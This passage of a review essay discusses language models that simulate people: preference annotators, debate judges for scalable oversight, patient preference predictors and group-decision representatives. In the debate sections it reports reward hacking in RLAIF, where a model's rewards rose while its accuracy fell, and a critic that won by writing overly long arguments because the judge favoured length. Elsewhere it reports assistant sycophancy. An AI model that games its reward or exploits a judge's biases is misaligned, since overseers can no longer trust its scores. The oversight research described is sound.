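| The person's own ratings of the same conversations | 68.8% | 0.57 |

A *τ* of 0.22 means that about 61 per cent of pairs were in the right order. The simulations fell far short of the figure in the last row, though that figure probably overstates how well people would agree with themselves weeks later, because it comes from ratings they gave in the same session.

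The simulated participants did much better on the overall ranking of the four models. Their estimates of the models' strengths correlated at least 0.98 with those from real participants, though a correlation over only four models is easy to inflate. When given the real conversations, GPT-4o also swapped the top two models. Real participants had rated the individually adapted model only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the one trained on pooled choices. Although the simulation got the large differences right, it was wrong about this close comparison, which a developer of personalized models most wants to settle.

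GPT-4o had trouble simulating individuals' preferences partly because it tended to favour models listed first, regardless of anyone's tastes. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model listed as best in 44.9 per cent of trials and the last in 7.2 per cent, compared with 24.1 and 28.6 per cent for people. Kirk and colleagues had randomized the order, so this tendency acted as noise and mostly cancelled out in the overall ranking. It would have biased that ranking if the same model had always been listed first.

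The simulated participants were idealized as conversation partners in much the same way as the simulated customers in agent tests. A model graded messages from 1 to 10 for sycophancy (excessive praise and agreement), and the simulated participants averaged 3.41, compared with 1.18 for real participants. The simulated participants talked about safe subjects such as work-life balance, while real participants also brought up abortion, immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

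This changed how the assistants behaved. When a real participant became more sycophantic, the assistant's next message tended to be more sycophantic too, but when a simulated participant did, it tended to be less so. A developer who tested for sycophancy with simulated users could therefore miss how it builds up between an assistant and a real person.

The simulations did reproduce one human weakness, ranking sycophantic answers higher about as strongly as real participants did. Training on real people's choices had made the models half a point more sycophantic, so replacing simulated annotators with people would not eliminate an assistant's flattery. The positive tone of existing preference datasets likewise does not come only from simulations.

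### Debates judged by models and by people

Safety researchers also use simulated annotators to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem that does not fully exist yet. One proposal is *debate*, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

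*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as "stand-ins for human judges". Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task. Debate made judges clearly more accurate than answering the question on their own only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

Three other studies put similar questions to people and models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories the judge had not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used disputed claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology.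 The table gives the percentage of correct judgements without and with help.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, models | 48 → 54 | 48 → 76 |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61 → 60 | 63 → 70 |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 51 → 49 | 41 → 58 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84 → 77 | 85 → 79 |

In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of both people and models by 28 points. A single consultant also helped people a lot but helped models little. The models' results correctly showed that debate helps, but they overstated its advantage over consultancy, which was 22 points for models and 10 for people.

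Carro and colleagues found that people judged more accurately with debate, but ended only a little above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Results varied among the model judges. Accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent for GPT-5.2 and fell from 72 to 48 per cent for the small Gemma 3 4B. It also fell for Claude Sonnet 4, but that could be due to chance. Most of these models knew most of the answers before the debate began, so they had less to gain than people who did not. The digital twins had the same excess knowledge, and here it hides the benefit that researchers are looking for.

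To match people's starting beliefs, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief about the topic into the judge's prompt. Among Claude judges given a false belief, the share of right answers fell from 13 per cent before the debate to 8 per cent after it. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, it rose from 4 to 20 per cent. The researchers told judges both to answer authentically from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. How far a simulated person can be persuaded may therefore depend mostly on how each model balances these two instructions.

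Rahman and colleagues simulated their human judges by giving GPT-4o each judge's demographic traits and COVID-19 beliefs. After debate, the simulated judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 per cent when they did not, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8 per cent, so adding the personas moved its accuracy further from that of the human judges.

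After debate, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person in 67.9 per cent of cases without a persona and 66.1 per cent with one. Two judges as accurate as GPT-4o and the person, but with nothing else in common, would agree about 60 per cent of the time because both are usually right. Personas were more useful after consultancy, raising agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent. Rahman and colleagues see the simulated judges' higher accuracy as a reason to use them for supervising AI. That may be sensible, but simulating people as more accurate judges of a debate than they are is rational idealization.

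### When the judge has to be human-like

If a developer intends to use a model as the judge, it doesn't matter whether the model resembles people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each solution was right. When the judge saw only the solution, the model over-optimized: rewards rose while accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic that argued against the solution raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent and kept it from falling afterwards. Because the researchers knew the correct answers, this finding doesn't depend on the judge resembling a person.

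The same is true of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), in which weaker models judged computer programs and logic puzzles. Debate improved the verdicts in three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

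Human supervisors might not benefit as much, because these experiments don't show that people would check a critic's claims. People may also be misled in different ways from a model judge. In early runs of the Gemini experiment, the critic learned to write very long arguments and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved this. People share that weakness to some extent. In PRISM-X, each extra 100 characters in a first answer went with 57 per cent higher odds of it being chosen. But a person who is tired, flattered or afraid of looking ignorant has weaknesses that a model judge may lack, so a debate that doesn't mislead the model could still mislead the person.

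A model can agree closely with human annotators without reproducing the differences between them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares model judges with human annotators using kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. On one dataset the best model scored 0.753, well below the human ceiling of 0.920. On another it scored 0.620 and people scored 0.562, so the model agreed with people better than they agreed with each other. A judge that always gave the most typical verdict could also do this, for the same reason that guessing the average answer beat the digital twins.

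Simulated annotators most need to resemble real people on questions of value or taste. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), which used a model as its only judge, acknowledges that the model may not replicate human judgement on subjective questions, where a judge's prior beliefs matter most. Such questions have no answer key for measuring accuracy, and researchers can find out whether a debate would persuade people only by showing it to people.

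## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient loses the capacity to make decisions, someone else has to choose their treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposes that a language model built from the patient's own writings and records should inform that choice. An error about one person hardly matters in a silicon sample, but this prediction concerns only one person and could affect whether they live.

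Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, leaving her with a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She never wrote an advance directive, a statement of the treatment she would want, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have chosen. In many countries, relatives in this position are supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing as the patient would if able.

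The personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on text by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors, and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. Developers could give medical records more influence than shopping history by repeating the records more often during training. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how much say the patient would want relatives to have, and how certain the patient would be. At least at first, the P4 would only advise the people who now make the decision.

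### How often relatives are right

The case for the P4 depends on how poorly *surrogates*, the people who decide for a patient, predict the patient's wishes without it. Researchers usually test them by asking patients and surrogates separately about the same hypothetical scenarios. The best-known review of such tests covered 2,595 pairs and 151 scenarios, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. Discussing treatment beforehand did not significantly improve their accuracy.

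These percentages mean little unless we know how much patients agree with one another. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered treatments for a stroke. In 96 per cent of pairs, the surrogate correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5 per cent of the patients said yes, so guessing yes for everyone would have been more accurate. Guessing the majority choice would also have beaten the surrogates in the next two scenarios, by 3.5 and 4.5 percentage points.

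Relatives' predictions clearly leave room for improvement, but a model could beat them just by predicting what most patients want, much as guessing the average answer beat the digital twins. Annette Rid and David Wendler had already proposed a predictor of this kind, which would use a large survey to estimate a patient's wishes from traits such as age and sex. Critics objected that it would leave out the patient's own values and reasons. The P4, which Rid and Wendler helped to propose, is meant to address that objection. If the P4 beat relatives but not the survey-based predictor, it would lose much of its justification.

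Besides accuracy, other arguments for it are that many relatives find the responsibility distressing and some patients have no relatives to ask. Earp and colleagues also cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

Patients also change their minds, which makes their wishes harder to predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. An old email could therefore mislead a model, just as an old conversation can mislead a relative.

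### The tests so far

Nobody appears to have published a test of the P4 as proposed, in which a model fine-tuned on someone's own writings predicts that person's treatment choices. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they were still working on a prototype.

The largest related test used ordinary machine learning instead of a language model. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) predicted whether 1,811 Swiss survey participants would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic traits, one on information likely to be in medical records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted better than the participants' own partners.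 Because even the demographic model did so, the result supports statistical prediction more clearly than personalization.

Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested GPT-4o with 15 adults who each considered five scenarios about resuscitation. The model and the participants agreed on 86.7 per cent of decisions. But the participants told the model their preferences in each round, which gave it much more direct evidence than a P4 would find in most people's emails. The study also covered only 75 decisions.

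Two other tests used invented patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic cancer patients from real patients' answers. GPT-4 saw 28 of each patient's choices between treatments and predicted another 20 with 70.5 per cent accuracy. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), largely the same team had GPT-4 predict choices between donor kidneys. It was 75.5 per cent accurate after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0 per cent accurate after seeing five. The kidney patients' choices came from a statistical model that gave each patient fixed preferences, so GPT-4 only had to work out those preferences, whereas real patients may be less consistent.

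Earp and colleagues are also encouraged by the interview-based simulations of Park and colleagues. They write that if a P4 reached "something like 85% accuracy", it would do much better than most surrogates. But that figure is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, and many of the questions had more than two options, so it is not comparable with the surrogates' 68 per cent.

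### Evidence about the patient, or about people in general

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the model adds nothing when a patient's records contain relevant evidence and misleads when they don't. If S once wrote to a friend that she would never want to live on a feeding tube, her family should read that message. They could then see when she wrote it and whether she was joking, which fine-tuning would obscure. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model would answer from patterns in its general training but still sound like her. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages and show them word for word.

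The second half of this argument fits other simulations, which often defaulted to typical answers. Earp and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by saying that developers can adjust how strongly the patient's data outweighs the original training. But this adjustment may not be easy, because in the mega-study, fine-tuning on other people's answers weakened the link between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated.

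But a patient may leave some evidence of her wishes without stating them clearly. Park and colleagues' interviews improved predictions even on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor implied. How S wrote about independence or illness might similarly improve a P4's predictions. It would be hard to tell, however, whether a prediction came from her values or from what people with similar lives usually want.

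Other critics argue that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasons behind a preference, which they think a language model cannot do. Earp and colleagues reply that this holds the model to a higher standard than relatives. If a man tells his daughter that he would refuse a ventilator, her report is useful even if she doesn't know why he would. This reply is good when the patient has already considered the situation, but weaker when the model has to extend an old opinion to a new situation, because the patient's reasons determine whether the opinion still applies.

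Relatives may also find it hard to contradict a machine's direct answer, especially one written in a confident tone. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision. The original proposal suggests that the model report its uncertainty. These safeguards would help only if the stated uncertainty is accurate.

A simpler alternative is to persuade more people to write advance directives. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of trying have had limited success. They also mention a suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive for the person to correct. This may be the most promising use of the model, because the person could still catch its mistakes.

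### When it might be right to improve on the person

Even with perfect data, developers would have to decide what a correct prediction is. A group of ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists who considered building a resuscitation predictor describes this problem on a BMJ blog. They could train it to predict either the instruction a patient had on file or the one the patient would have wanted.

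Earp and colleagues put the patient's deeper values ahead of the decision the patient would actually have made. They argue that doctors should not withhold intravenous medicine from an unconscious patient who had refused injections only because of a morbid fear of needles. They therefore want the simulation to leave out irrational fear and weakness of will, which is a kind of idealization.

The philosopher Peter Railton gives the best-known defence of this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). He argues that what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for the actual one. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead. He would take into account that the actual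 Lonnie is thirsty and confused, even though he is neither himself.

On this view, an error that makes a simulation misleading in a survey can be an advantage when deciding for a patient. The twins misrepresented consumers by almost always giving the right answer about what a hidden fee was, but whoever decides for a patient should know what dialysis does. A simulation that corrected the patient's factual mistakes but kept their values would be less faithful to what the patient would have said, and possibly more useful to them.

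Connie Rosati criticizes such theories in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). To compare all the lives open to her, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. Some of that knowledge requires experiences or traits that would change her, and traits that help her appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. The fully informed person might then care about such different things that it is unclear why the actual person should accept her advice. Perhaps S could fully understand life with a severe disability only by living it, which might change what she values.

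Rosati's criticism allows some corrections. In a later article, *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), she argues that the person must be able to care about the results of the improved conditions when reflecting under ordinary good conditions. Most patients would presumably want someone to correct a mistake about their chances of survival, but they would be much less likely to want someone to replace their view of what makes survival worthwhile.

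### One decision about dialysis

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, describe a woman who has spent almost a week on a ventilator and whose kidneys are failing. Her children must decide whether she should have dialysis. Suppose that she will die without it, and that with it she will either go home or survive with lasting dependence on machines. The numbers below are invented. Going home is worth 1 to her and death is worth 0, so she would accept dialysis if its expected value is above 0:

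expected value = chance of going home × 1 + chance of dependence × value of dependence

| Version of the patient | Chance of going home | Value of dependence | Expected value | Dialysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With her own beliefs and values | 80% | −2 | +0.4 | Yes |
| With accurate beliefs and her own values | 40% | −2 | −0.8 | No |
| With accurate beliefs and the model's values | 40% | −0.5 | +0.1 | Yes |

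The woman is too optimistic about dialysis. Correcting her belief changes her answer to no, because she strongly dislikes the idea of depending on machines. This is an improvement by her own standards. The last version also has the facts right, but it treats dependence as a minor drawback, so it is an improvement only by the model's standards. Both versions would look to her children like predictions of what she would want if she were well informed.

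Earp and colleagues suggest testing a P4's accuracy against what competent people say they would choose in hypothetical scenarios. That test would favour the wrong version here, because this woman would have said yes. It would count the model's values as correct and the accurate correction of her beliefs as an error. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving participants accurate information about each treatment before asking what they would choose.

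Some models do have their own treatment leanings. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared three chatbots' recommendations with a hospital team's decisions about unruptured brain aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. ChatGPT recommended intervention more often than the team did for all four wordings of the case. Gemini did so for one, and Claude had no significant lean.

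*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that four models always acknowledged the patient's stated values, but these values shifted the models' recommendations by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of treatment aggressiveness. A model's statement that it considered a patient's values is therefore weak evidence that those values determined its recommendation.

The models in these two studies were giving advice, so they might behave differently when simulating a patient. The digital twins provide more direct evidence. In Zhang and Ma's vaccine scenario, the twins produced by most models refused far less often than people did. Twins also seemed to favor socially desirable answers. A reward model trained on biased choices can learn the wrong preference regardless of how many choices there are, so more data about patients in general would not necessarily correct this tendency.

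Relatives have the same problem. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates cannot entirely put their own wishes aside. But those wishes differ from family to family, while a model that many hospitals use could skew the predictions for all their patients in the same direction. A safer design would first predict what the patient would have said, then show separately which of the patient's beliefs the doctors think were mistaken and how correcting them changes the prediction. The family could then accept the medical facts and reject a change in the patient's values.

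### Agents that represent people in group decisions

A related proposal would let models speak for individuals in a group. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. People in groups of three to five each wrote an opinion on a political question. A model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticized the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers fine-tuned other models to write a person's criticism from the question, the person's opinion and the draft, then tested them on new people and questions.

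They judged a representative by whether the group reached an outcome its members would value equally, so the representative's wording did not have to match the person's. Replacing people's criticisms with those of fine-tuned models lowered agreement with the final statement little or not at all, but a model estimated that agreement and nobody asked the people themselves. The drafting model also tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so a representative could misstate a minority view without affecting the result.

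In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. The larger fine-tuned model kept this warning, while the smaller one only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. Jarrett and colleagues intend such representatives for testing decision procedures before people use them, and do not recommend them as substitutes for the people accountable for a decision.
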